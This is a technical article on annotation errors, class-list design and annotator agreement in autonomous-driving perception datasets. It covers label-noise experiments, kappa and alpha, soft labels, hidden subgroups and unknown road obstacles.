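Researchers measure the damage from label errors by adding errors on purpose. Errors in training labels make the detector worse, while those in test labels only make its score misleading.

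*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) reports an experiment that used labels for only 10% of KITTI. Randomly changing the class of 20% of the labelled objects lowered the detector's mean average precision from 47.2 to 35.9, and an automatic correction step brought it back to 42.6. The paper also reports that errors in box position did about as much harm as errors in class. Each error probably matters more with so few labels than it would in a large dataset, and the paper notes that human annotators rarely confuse classes.

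In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel, in 30 sequences from Argoverse 2, a truck dataset and a private collection. Such errors can arise because a rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at motorway speed moves three metres in that time. If annotators fit the box to points scanned early or late in the sweep, it ends up behind or ahead of the car's position at the frame's timestamp.

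They then shifted the boxes in Argoverse 2's validation set at random by similar amounts and rescored an existing detector. Its average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than the 2.3-point gap between this detector and the previous best. The experiment probably overstates the effect for the whole dataset, because the researchers had estimated the errors from the ten sequences with the fastest traffic.

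Penquitt and colleagues added missing boxes to KITTI's test labels. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 on the old test labels and 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions and wasn't trained on those original labels, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Some of its supposed false positives had been real objects. But the new test labels also cover the "don't care" regions, so part of RT-DETR's drop probably comes from counting objects that the original evaluation ignored.

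### Eighteen types of annotation error

In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues catalogued what practitioners regard as annotation errors. They sorted about 1,050 passages from 19 interviews into 64 themes. After merging themes and dropping those that came up three times or fewer, they grouped the remaining 18 types under completeness, accuracy and consistency. Four industry experts reviewed the catalogue, and one called it a "failure-mode catalogue" for tracing weaknesses in perception systems.

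The table rearranges the 18 types by where the main fault lies, though several could go in more than one row.

| Main fault | Types in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| The label departs from the guideline | wrong class label, bounding-box errors, attribute omission, bias-driven errors |
| The guideline allows different answers | inter-annotator disagreement, ambiguous instructions, insufficient guidance |
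| The class list or its rules don't fit the task | granularity mismatch, edge-case omission |
| The recordings or sensors | selection bias, synchronization issues, cross-modality misalignment |
| The organization of the work | no feedback loop, gaps in privacy compliance, annotators who don't know what the labels are for, information lost between teams, too few checks and records, no shared standards |

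Only the four types in the top row are strictly label errors. Saeeda and colleagues put "granularity mismatch" under accuracy, but one of their examples is a faulty category. A head of research described using a class list from the US that "didn't include trams". If the guideline for such a list required annotators to label trams as buses, every tram labelled "bus" would count as correct, and a supplier could meet a 95% accuracy target with nothing in the data labelled as a tram.

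The experts valued this catalogue because it helps find the causes of errors. It doesn't show how common or harmful each type of error is, since the researchers counted mentions in interviews.

### Why a faulty category produces no noise

In defining the noise matrix, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang explicitly assume that every example has a true label from the class list. In the notation used earlier, the class list and guideline map an object's real kind *k* to a target *g*(*k*). For a driving dataset, the true class in the matrix is *g*(*k*), and noise is the rate at which recorded labels differ from it. The calculation does not use *k*, so if the guideline assigns wheelchair users to "void" and every annotator complies, the noise is zero.

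A coarser class list can make the labels look more accurate. Suppose a dataset has 900 adults and 100 children, and annotators label 1% of the adults as children and 10% of the children as adults. That makes 9 + 10 = 19 wrong labels, or 1.9%. If the team merges the two classes into "pedestrian", all 19 errors disappear. Merging classes can never raise the measured error rate, so a team that chose its list by this measure would tend to merge too much.

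Adding a row for wheelchair users to the matrix would expose the fault, because it would show that annotators record them as void with a probability of 1. But somebody has to think of the row first, and confident learning can't fill it in, because its threshold for a class is the average confidence over the objects with that label. If no object has the label, that average is undefined.

Audits by people can have the same limit. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators searched for seven listed classes in KITTI and eight in Cityscapes, so they weren't looking for unlisted objects such as a dog or a fallen mattress. Kang and colleagues searched for cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles.

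### Whether clusters of errors can reveal a missing class

A search for label errors may still reveal faulty categories. When Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang listed the most frequent confusions in ImageNet's training set, they mostly found problems with the class list. Their method put 645 images labelled "projectile" under "missile", but a missile is a projectile. It also found many confusions between "tub" and "bathtub", and between two classes that were both called "maillot", a type of swimsuit. An engineer who saw these results would fix the class list instead of relabelling thousands of images. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* also traces some of the inconsistencies it found to the class list.

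These examples all involve overlapping classes, so the confusion appears between two entries on the list. An object with no class is harder to notice. Confident learning doesn't count an object when the model spreads its confidence evenly over the classes. Northcutt and colleagues consider this an advantage because objects from outside the list then don't distort the estimate. But the uncounted objects are the ones to examine when looking for a missing class.

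Reviewing detections that match no label is probably the best way to find classes missing from driving data. If a detector repeatedly reports pedestrians where the annotators labelled nothing, and a reviewer sees that many of them are people in wheelchairs, the reviewer has found a gap in the class list. This works when the missing kind of object resembles a listed class closely enough for the detector to report it. If the detector has learned to ignore a mattress, there are no detections of it to review. The method also misses classes that have been merged, because a child reported as a pedestrian matches its label.

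The reviewer also has to look for patterns. Penquitt and colleagues let annotators answer "can't solve" when an object was ambiguous or unrecognizable, and kept only boxes where one class received more than half the votes. That makes sense for a benchmark, but the rejected boxes are a natural place to look for objects that fit no class.

Even a clear cluster of apparent errors doesn't show that the class list is wrong. In KITTI, for example, the largest such group lies in regions that the dataset's creators chose to leave out. Whether those objects should count depends on what a car needs to notice, and how far ahead.

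## What annotator agreement measures

A team can check its labels without knowing the right answers by giving the same recordings to two or more people and counting how often their labels match. Car industry practitioners treat frequent matches as a sign of quality. An annotation expert told Saeeda and colleagues that "consensus is essential" and that annotators' outputs should align to ensure accuracy. But two annotators can agree because they make the same mistake or follow the same bad rule.

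### Agreement beyond chance

Observed agreement, *p*_o, is the share of objects that both annotators put in the same class. It looks impressive whenever one class dominates. If 95% of the people in a dataset are pedestrians, two annotators who hand out labels at random in that proportion will still agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

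Here *p*_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is the sum, over all classes, of the share of objects that the first annotator put in the class multiplied by the second annotator's share for that class. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*_o is the share of label pairs that differ, and *D*_e is the share that would differ in pairs drawn at random from all the labels. Cohen's kappa compares two people who have both labelled every object, while alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some labelled only part of the data.

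### Twenty scooter riders

Suppose two annotators sort 1,000 people into pedestrians and riders:

| | Second annotator: pedestrian | Second annotator: rider |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: pedestrian | 940 | 10 |
| First annotator: rider | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 980 people, so *p*_o is 0.98. Each annotator labeled 950 people as pedestrians and 50 as riders, so *p*_e is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Kappa is therefore 0.075/0.095, or about 0.79, and alpha is almost the same. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) gives the usual benchmarks as 0.67 for good agreement and 0.8 for very good, so both values count as good.

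Now suppose that the 20 disputed people are the only electric scooter riders in the data. The annotators agreed on none of them, but this barely lowers the overall agreement figures because scooter riders make up only 2% of the total.

The team responds by adding a rule for hard cases that counts scooter riders as pedestrians. If both annotators follow it, they agree on all 1,000 people and kappa rises to 1. Training then pushes the model to label scooter riders as pedestrians. A planner that uses the average walking speed in nuScenes would predict that a scooter rider covers 2.6 metres in two seconds, but a rider travelling at 20 km/h covers 11 metres.

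The opposite rule, that scooter riders are riders, would also raise kappa to 1, so a team can't use kappa to choose between the two rules. Published guidelines differ. Waymo labels people on electric kick scooters as pedestrians, while *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) lists "scooter" among the vehicle types for its rider class.

Kappa can even be higher under both rules than under a more informative class list. Suppose the team gives scooter riders their own class, and the annotators disagree on four of the 20 because they can't tell the scooter from a bicycle. Kappa is then about 0.965, lower than under either rule, even though only this option records what these people are riding. The original disagreement was also useful, because a reviewer who looked through the 20 mismatches would have noticed the scooters, and either rule removes those mismatches.

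### Matching boxes first

The example assumes that both annotators worked from the same list of 1,000 people. In a detection dataset, each annotator draws boxes on an image where nobody has numbered the objects. If one draws five boxes and the other draws four, someone has to work out which boxes refer to the same object before comparing classes. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, describe a procedure:

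1. Compare every pair of boxes from different annotators, taking 1 minus their intersection over union as the distance, and discard pairs that are too far apart.
2. Match the remaining boxes, starting with the closest pairs and taking pairs with the same class before pairs with different ones.
3. Make a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each object. If an annotator drew no box for an object, enter "no object", and treat this as another class. If the annotator never received the image, leave the cell empty.
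4. Calculate alpha for each image and average the results.

In a hypothetical image, two annotators mark the same three cars and the same person, but the first calls the person a pedestrian and the second calls them a rider. The first also marks a pedestrian whom the second missed. Alpha is 0.38 if the team records the missed pedestrian as "no object", and 0.46 if it compares only the objects that both annotators marked. This choice matters for driving data because Penquitt and colleagues found far more missing boxes than wrong classes in KITTI.

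Measured agreement also depends on the distance limit for matching boxes. If boxes need an overlap of 50% to match, and two annotators' boxes around the same distant pedestrian overlap by only 45%, they count as two objects, each missed by one annotator. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst set the limit from the data by comparing distances between annotators' boxes on the same image with distances between boxes from different images, which can only be close by chance. They put the limit at the distance that is equally likely in both groups.

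### How well annotators agree on driving data

Two annotators' pixel labels can be compared directly, without matching objects first. Cordts and colleagues had 30 Cityscapes images labeled a second time by different annotators, with the same quality control, and 96% of the pixels received the same label both times. Agreement rose to 98% when they excluded pixels that either annotator had marked void. Annotators were told to mark anything unclear as void, so the 98% figure leaves out many of the doubtful cases.

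Road, buildings and sky also fill most of a street image. Each image has about two million pixels and contains seven people on average. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers 0.05% of the image. If all seven people were that small and the annotators disagreed about every one, agreement would fall by about a third of a percentage point.

*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) reports the best-known comparison of human box labels on driving data. Three experienced labellers independently relabelled five sequences chosen at random from Waymo's validation set, following Waymo's labelling protocol. The researchers then scored the new labels against the released ones as if they came from a detector. For vehicles, the labellers' average precision was 86.5 when a match required 70% overlap and 60.5 when it required 80%. The researchers' automatic labeller,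 which could use the whole recording, scored 85.4 and 56.9. Where a labeller's box matched a released one, the two overlapped by 81% on average, but beyond 50 metres the average was 73%, just above the standard 70% threshold for a correct detection.

The study tested whether people found the same vehicles and drew similar boxes. It could not test whether they chose the same class, because Waymo uses a single class for all vehicles.

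A later automatic labeller, *DetZero* (2023), scored 90.2 on the same five sequences, higher than the human labellers. The paper notes that the human labellers worked from single frames, while the released labels drew on several. DetZero had also trained on Waymo's released labels, so it could have learned Waymo's labelling habits. Its score shows that it reproduces those labels more closely than a new human labeller does, but not that it locates vehicles more accurately.

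Annotators can also agree about classes while overlooking objects. For *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles filmed by traffic cameras, between three and nine people labelled each image, and the most common choice of class became the label. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.862. The consensus had a true-positive rate of 78.4% and a false-negative rate of 15.7% when compared with expert labels. Kappa covered only the class labels, so vehicles that everyone missed did not lower it. The annotators also started from the same pre-drawn boxes, which made their work less independent. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst excluded datasets with automated suggestions from their main analysis for this reason. Commercial labelling tools often show annotators a model's guess, so high agreement in production may partly result from that shared guess.

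Annotators agree less when they judge what a car should do. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three people marked every acceptable combination of speed and steering for each of 1,768 driving scenes. They gave identical answers for 78.5%, and the team settled the other 380 scenes. Agreement was lower for road hazards, where annotators differed over whether to steer around an object or stay in lane, and whether to slow down for something the car could drive over. Annotators applying the nuScenes debris clause make a similar judgement but record it as an object class.

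### A ceiling on detector scores

If annotators contradict each other in the test labels, no detector can match all of them. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) estimated how much this limits scores, using 5,000 images that two people had labelled independently for LVIS, a general photograph collection with 1,203 classes. They treated one person's labels as correct and the other's as a detector's output, switched the roles at random, and calculated the mean average precision on 1,000 samples of the images. The score fell between 62.6 and 67.5 in 95% of samples. Co-DETR, a leading detector at the time, scored 66.8, so they concluded that better labels would now help more than better models.

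A detector can exceed this ceiling. In one LVIS image, one annotator drew the box around a cupboard to include its drawer, and the other left the drawer out. If most annotators include drawers, a detector that learns to include them can score higher than two annotators compared with each other. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge this, and it could also help explain how DetZero outscored people. Passing the ceiling may therefore mean only that a detector has learned the majority's habits.

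Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also measured agreement in COCO and Open Images, where the original and repeat annotators had followed different guidelines. Agreement was much lower, with mean scores of 28.4 for COCO and 20.6 for Open Images. The change in guidelines may explain much of the difference, but the files also had other faults, including incomplete annotations, and the researchers excluded both datasets from their estimates of the ceiling. The study included no driving dataset, so the LVIS figure can't serve as a limit for nuScenes or Waymo.

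### The case for removing disagreement

Many engineers treat disagreement between annotators as noise and want a single label for each object. Standard benchmarks require one answer to mark a detection right or wrong, and customers need a way to check what a supplier delivers. Voting also works with fairly few annotators. In BMD-45, two annotators matched the final consensus 94.3% of the time, and five matched it 98.2%. If one annotator in five clicked the wrong button, keeping that vote would add nothing useful to the training data.

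Another option is to drop the disputed objects. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, tested this on EuroCity Persons. Their measure of ambiguity uses answers to the question of whether an object is a human being, with "can't tell" allowed:

$$a = 1 - \gamma \cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{yes}}{n_{yes} + n_{no}} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Here *γ* is the share of annotators who gave a definite answer. If five of ten annotators say yes, three say no and two can't tell, *a* is 1 − 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.8. The published dataset has only one label per object, so Schwirten and colleagues used a model to predict how annotators would have answered.

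They removed every object with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more from the training data. The detector's precision improved and its recall fell slightly. It did better overall on most of the test sets, but worse on the one with heavily hidden pedestrians, because people behind cars and other obstacles are over-represented among the ambiguous objects. This threshold would also have removed the object in the example, although five of the eight annotators with a definite opinion saw a person.

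DetZero's labels had a similar effect. A detector trained on 10% human and 90% automatic labels scored 78.9 on pedestrians, versus 77.5 for one trained only on human labels. The automatic labels left out some distant and difficult pedestrians, which the researchers say led the detector to report fewer false positives. For a car, the gain in precision has to be weighed against later detection of the people who are hardest to see.

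### The case for keeping it

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that disagreement often carries information about the example or the categories, and that forcing annotators to agree destroys this information. Barbara Plank made a related argument in 2022, using the term "human label variation". According to Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, she distinguishes methods that resolve variation, by combining labels or filtering out noise, from methods that learn from it, by using all the individual labels or adding them to a single agreed label.

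In practice, engineers can keep disagreement as a soft label, which gives each class its share of the votes. Suppose three of ten annotators think a dark shape is a pedestrian. By majority vote it becomes background. With a soft label, the loss is

$$L = -0.3 \ln p - 0.7 \ln(1 - p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.3, so training pushes the model to report a possible pedestrian instead of nothing.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* cites earlier work in which soft labels made detectors more accurate and their confidence more realistic, particularly in crowded scenes. The paper's own annotators disagreed most about pedestrians who were far away, badly lit or partly hidden in a crowd. A cautious driver would slow down for these people, which is a good reason to keep the minority's votes.

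If 30% of annotators label a blurred shape as a person, that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that it is one, because people looking at the same unclear image can all be wrong. Engineers could check by following such shapes into later frames, where the view is clearer, and counting how many turn out to be people. Repeated labelling is also expensive. In simulations by Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, agreement scores stopped improving much beyond six to eight annotators, but even three annotators triple the labelling work. Their earlier paper recommends having several annotators label only a portion of the data.

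Soft labels also record only the disagreement that the class list allows. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a project in which annotators could write in their own labels. The researchers dropped those answers to fit a fixed list of eight emotions, and note that this can make annotators seem to agree more than they did. If six people label a scooter rider "pedestrian" and four write "scooter" under "other", dropping the four answers leaves a unanimous vote for "pedestrian".

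### Blurred images and unclear definitions

Much of this dispute depends on why annotators disagree. Schwirten and colleagues separate doubts caused by conditions in the image, such as darkness or an obstacle, from doubts caused by the class definitions. A soft label suits the dark shape, which nobody can identify. Labelling the scooter rider 50% pedestrian and 50% rider would also be safer than expecting only walking behaviour, since the planner could prepare for either speed. But the rider may be in plain view and the annotators sure of what they saw, in which case a scooter class or attribute would record it directly.

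Showing annotators more of the recording can often reveal whether they disagree because of poor visibility or an unclear class definition. If they then agree, the problem was visibility; otherwise the definition probably needs work, especially if they keep confusing the same two classes. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), a study of cloud and visibility labels, found repeated confusion of this kind. Despite written rules, labellers voted "obscured" for 59% of the images that the reference annotator labelled "cloudy". Every labeller with more than 30 votes showed this confusion, so replacing the labellers wouldn't have helped. The reference annotator also changed 54% of the exact labels when relabelling images three months later.

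The way votes divide is also informative. In their simulations, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst found lower agreement when six annotators split three against three than when one person differed from five. A recurring even split suggests that annotators are reading the guideline in two ways. A lone dissenter may be careless, but could also be the only person who noticed an object, such as a scooter.

### When agreement says something about the category

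Agreement is evidence about a category if annotators worked separately, had no rule for the case, and were free to answer "none of these". If they all still called scooter riders pedestrians, that would show that people readily see the two as the same kind of road user, but not that the two move alike.

When annotators are given a rule, their agreement shows that they understood it and could apply it. If they apply it inconsistently, the training data will be inconsistent too. Saeeda and colleagues report that companies struggle to measure agreement on hard cases, which are subjective and have no definitive answer. A rule can make agreement easy to measure by supplying an answer, even if that answer is not good for driving.

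Schwirten and colleagues describe a widely used rule that anyone on a bicycle with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. Annotators can apply it consistently whenever the feet are visible. Under this rule, a cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot down is a pedestrian, and becomes a rider when they lift that foot to set off. Two annotators could agree on every frame, but a planner that relied on the label would predict walking speed until the cyclist was already moving. To find out whether the rule separates the classes usefully, the team would need to compare the labels with how people in each class move over the next few seconds.

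## When a class list makes a model generalize wrongly

A perception model misgeneralizes when it performs well on data similar to its training data but makes systematic errors once deployed. A faulty category can cause this even when every label is correct.

A detector might find 95% of the people in its test recordings but only 30% of the wheelchair users it passes on the road. The class list could be the cause if training treats wheelchair users as background. The detector would then learn to ignore them, and more recordings might not help because they would add more examples of wheelchair users treated as background. If the detector had instead trained with suitable labels but on too few wheelchair users, more recordings would improve it. A detector that was inaccurate in general would miss people of every kind, and the test would show this.

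A class list can make a model generalize wrongly when it merges classes, leaves objects unlabelled, draws class boundaries that depend on context, or uses classes to stand in for motion. The best experiments are on merged classes and unlabelled objects, and most used medical images or ordinary photographs.

### A failing group inside a merged class

Training lowers the average loss over all examples. If a class contains a large group and a small one, a model can reach a low average loss by relying on features that are common in the large group. It then fails on members of the small group that lack those features. Researchers call this hidden stratification, because no label separates the groups and the failure is easy to overlook.

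One example comes from chest X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for a dataset of 112,120 X-rays with labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert as treatment. The radiologist then labelled the test cases by whether they had a drain.

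The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the test cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected treated patients. The model was worse at recognizing the condition in untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

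A merged class can also hide a group that is just hard to classify. In the same paper, a model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two causes of such gaps. A group may be inherently hard because it resembles another class, or it may be so rare that training to reduce average error neglects it. In a constructed example, a simple linear model's accuracy on a rare group falls towards zero as the group's share of the data shrinks, although a different model could classify nearly all of the group correctly.

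They also tested whether subgroup labels help. One of their datasets, CelebA, contains photographs of faces that a model has to sort into "blond" and "not blond". Only 6% of the blond faces are men. With standard training, overall accuracy was 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst subgroup was 40.3%. The researchers then used the subgroup labels to minimize the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta \max_c \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, z_i = c} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

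Here *z*ᵢ is the subgroup of example *i*, *y*ᵢ is its class, *n*_c is the number of examples in subgroup *c*, and ℓ is the loss. The model still predicts only "blond" or "not blond". Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose by 49 points to 89.3%, while overall accuracy fell by 2.9 points to 92.8%. Accepting that tradeoff is a choice about values, and making it this way requires subgroup labels.

Driving data show similar gaps, but their causes are less clear. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images containing 19,524 adults and 591 children. They counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of the adults and 43.89% of the children. Faster R-CNN, a widely used general detector, missed 5.24% of the adults and 26.06% of the children.

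A single pedestrian class doesn't fully explain this result. The detectors also had no separate classes for men and women, but they missed 20.32% of men and 21.52% of women, a difference that was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. Adding a child class wouldn't change that number of pixels. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the image would show how much of the gap is due to size.

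Some groups are also too specific for a practical class list. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on pedestrians in different poses. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. Parked cars hide people's lower bodies, but "pedestrian with hidden legs" would be an odd class. The better remedy is probably more training examples of such people.

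### Unlabelled objects trained as background

A detector that trains on unlabelled objects as background may also reject similar objects on the road.

*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) isolates this effect by training a detector, Mask R-CNN, on labels for only 20 of the 80 classes in COCO, a photograph collection. Objects from the other 60 classes stayed in the images without labels. The detector's average recall on these objects was 10.9%. This is the share of them it found, averaged over several overlap thresholds, with at most 100 boxes per image.

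Two further experiments kept the same 20 classes but changed which parts of the images counted as background. Taking background examples only from areas mostly inside labelled boxes, where unlabelled objects are less likely, raised recall to 18.0%. A more elaborate method raised it to 30.8%. It cut out the labelled objects and pasted them onto a small patch of the same photograph, enlarged to fill the frame. Such a small patch rarely contained another object. This method also changed how the detector trained on real images, so the simpler change is clearer evidence that treating unlabelled objects as background does harm.

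The detector had often located the objects before rejecting them. Mask R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain something and then classifies them. Its proposals covered 22.9% of the objects of unlabelled kinds, about twice the share in its final output. Recall also dropped sharply when the researchers discarded boxes with less than 1% confidence. Even a planner that brakes for a possible pram at 1% confidence would therefore miss many objects that the detector had located.

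The model missed fewer objects from unlisted classes when they resembled a listed class. With standard training, recall was 78.6% for bears, perhaps because dogs and horses were among the 20 classes, but 28.6% for elephants and 0.4% for carrots. Training with the pasted backgrounds raised recall for elephants to 67.2% but lowered it slightly for bears, to 76.5%.

The gain was smaller on street scenes. The researchers trained on eight Cityscapes classes and tested on 35 classes, including animals, bins and mailboxes, in Mapillary Vistas, another street dataset. Average recall over all 35 rose from 11.1% with the standard detector to 14.0% with the improved one. In one Cityscapes image, the improved detector found a baby carriage that the standard one missed, but it still missed a dog. The researchers suggest that eight classes offer too little variety for a detector to learn what objects in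 general look like.

### What training code does with void objects

The harm depends on whether engineers mask void objects from the loss or only remove their labels. MMDetection3D's *NuScenes Dataset for 3D Object Detection*, a tutorial for an open-source detection toolkit, describes a typical procedure for training on lidar data. The software loads the points and boxes, then randomly rotates, scales and flips the scene. It drops anything out of range, then keeps only the boxes whose class is on the benchmark's list.

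The recipe doesn't delete the lidar points on void objects or mask the area around them, so a wheelchair user's box disappears while the points remain. Unless other code masks those points, the detector trains on the wheelchair user as background. The recipe also doesn't remove the points inside bicycle racks, as Caesar and colleagues did, so the same would happen to the bicycles in them.

Masking seems to have a very different effect. *SemanticKITTI* has a class called "other-object" for things like benches and bins, which training normally ignores. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) trained models to find unusual objects in lidar scans and found them highly sensitive to objects that training had ignored. The researchers had to exclude these objects from scoring because they could distort the results. This sensitivity could be useful in a car, since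 an object flagged as unusual has at least been detected.

| What engineers do with a void object | Effect on training | Likely result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only its label | the loss rises if the model reports it | the model suppresses it and similar objects |
| Mask its region or delete its points | no direct effect | the result depends on what it resembles, and an anomaly detector may flag it |
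| Give it an "other" class | the loss rises if the model misses it | the model reports similar objects as "other" |

A benchmark's class list alone doesn't reveal which treatment engineers chose.

### Obstacles that never appeared in training

Removing labels is a problem for objects in the training recordings, but a car will also meet objects that the recordings never contained. Researchers call these situations open-set conditions. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) explains that a network with a fixed class list has to choose from that list, and it often assigns an unknown object to a known class with high confidence.

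Nekrasov and colleagues tested this on real roads with a 128-beam lidar. They recorded 70 sequences with objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards, nearly all of which they placed on quiet roads while spotters watched for traffic. They chose objects that didn't appear in the training data or in the nuScenes classes for debris and pushable objects. The models scored how unusual each lidar point was, and the researchers calculated average precision over the points.

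The best method, which combined three separately trained models, scored 5.17 out of 100. In one scene, a model labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high confidence. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute such errors partly to familiar surroundings, since models are trained on scenes where vehicles are on roads. Training on the unlabelled regions as an extra class scored 3.92, compared with 0.95 for a simple measure of the model's confidence, so a general "other" class may help without solving the problem.

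Scores have improved quickly. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists a score of 6.94 for the three-model method on the dataset's validation scenes. By November 2026, Zhang, Wang and Zuo had reached 35.67 on the same scenes in *ReinSeg* by adding camera images to the lidar data. They trained the model using labels for known classes only, so a model with a fixed class list can still detect some unknown objects.

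These scores are better than they look, because obstacles account for only 87,499 of about 194 million validation points, so a random ranking would score about 0.05. But false alarms are still common. When Zhang and colleagues' method catches 95% of the obstacle points, it also flags 10.61% of the normal points, down from 34.85% for the method it builds on. In an average scan, it wrongly flags about 10,500 points and correctly flags 42.

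Camera images make the task easier in some settings. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced a benchmark with one task for previously unseen objects and another for every object on the road, known or unknown. On the unseen-object task, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an area under the precision–recall curve of 92.83 out of 100, without retraining the underlying network. This score and the STU score don't measure equally hard problems, because the objects in this task are diverse and visually striking, whereas most of the STU obstacles reflect fewer than 50 lidar points on average.

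### Classes that follow context

If an object's surroundings predict its label, a model can reduce its loss by recognizing the surroundings. Such a model fails when the object appears somewhere else.

Sohoni and colleagues measured this on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds. In 95% of the images, land birds appear on land and water birds on water. A model with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy overall but only 63.3% on its worst combination of bird and background. The labels were correct and depended only on species, but the model relied on the background because it usually predicted the label.

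In driving, a class definition may refer to an object's surroundings. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of unknown objects recorded in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness. Its annotators label an unlisted object "outlier" if it is on or right beside the road, but "other-object" if it is a permanent fixture away from the road. A small bin on the road is an outlier, while one on the far side of the pavement is an other-object and doesn't count in the score.

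This is a sensible definition of a hazard, but a model trained to tell these two labels apart could do so mostly by checking where the road is, and might then ignore a bin rolling towards the road. Yan and colleagues avoid teaching this shortcut because they train their models only on known classes. The rule affects which detections count in their test.

Clothing could create a similar shortcut. If a list separates construction workers from other pedestrians, a high-visibility vest predicts the label in most training images. A model might then mistake a cyclist's vest for a sign of roadworks, or fail to recognize a worker in a plain jacket. A model could also rely on crosswalks to recognize pedestrians. The risk showed in 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Experiments on Waterbirds show that networks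 take such shortcuts, but they don't measure how often vests or crosswalks mislead a driving model.

### Classes that stand in for motion

A planner that predicts movement from class can make a bad forecast even when the model classifies the object correctly under the guideline's definition.

*MicroVision* notes that an electric scooter rider can look like a pedestrian from a distance but travel as fast as a cyclist. Suppose a rider is 11 metres from the point where their path crosses a car's, and both will reach it in two seconds. A planner that assumes the average walking speed would calculate that the rider needs about 8.5 seconds to get there, and therefore that there is no need to brake.

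Measured speed can prevent this mistake. In the nuScenes tests, PointPillars had an average speed error of 0.43 metres per second on the bicycles it detected. Even with an error of that size, a planner using the measured speed would still predict a collision between the scooter and the car, and would brake. The camera-only detector MonoDIS had larger errors, at 0.93 metres per second for bicycles and 3.15 for motorcycles. These averages include parked vehicles, so they probably understate the error for moving ones.

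An object's class matters most to forecasts of its path when the car lacks a good speed estimate. A separate class for scooter riders looks feasible, since the annotators of *MicroVision* agreed on it with a kappa of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for pedestrians. But this agreement is only evidence that people can recognize the class. To show that an object's assigned class causes wrong forecasts, researchers would have to change it while keeping the measured motion the same, and compare the predicted paths.

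### Distinctions that networks keep

A network may still represent a distinction that its labels leave out. Sohoni and colleagues argue that if two groups within a class produced identical internal features, the model would treat them identically, so a gap in accuracy between the groups means that their features differ at least somewhat.

GEORGE is a method for finding hidden groups within a class without subgroup labels. It trains a model normally, clusters the examples in each class by similar features, and then retrains to improve performance on the worst cluster. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 63.3% to 76.2%. In a skin cancer model, it also separated benign lesions that had needed a biopsy from other benign lesions, without using any biopsy information.

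However, the distinction between subgroups may be faint. On CelebA, only 14% of the cluster that best matched blond men were blond men, and the second round of training raised accuracy on the worst subgroup only from 40.3% to 53.7%. With features from a network trained on a much larger and more general image collection, 93% of the matching cluster were blond men, and accuracy on the worst subgroup reached 87.3%. So training on "blond" and "not blond" had made the difference between men and women hard to recover.

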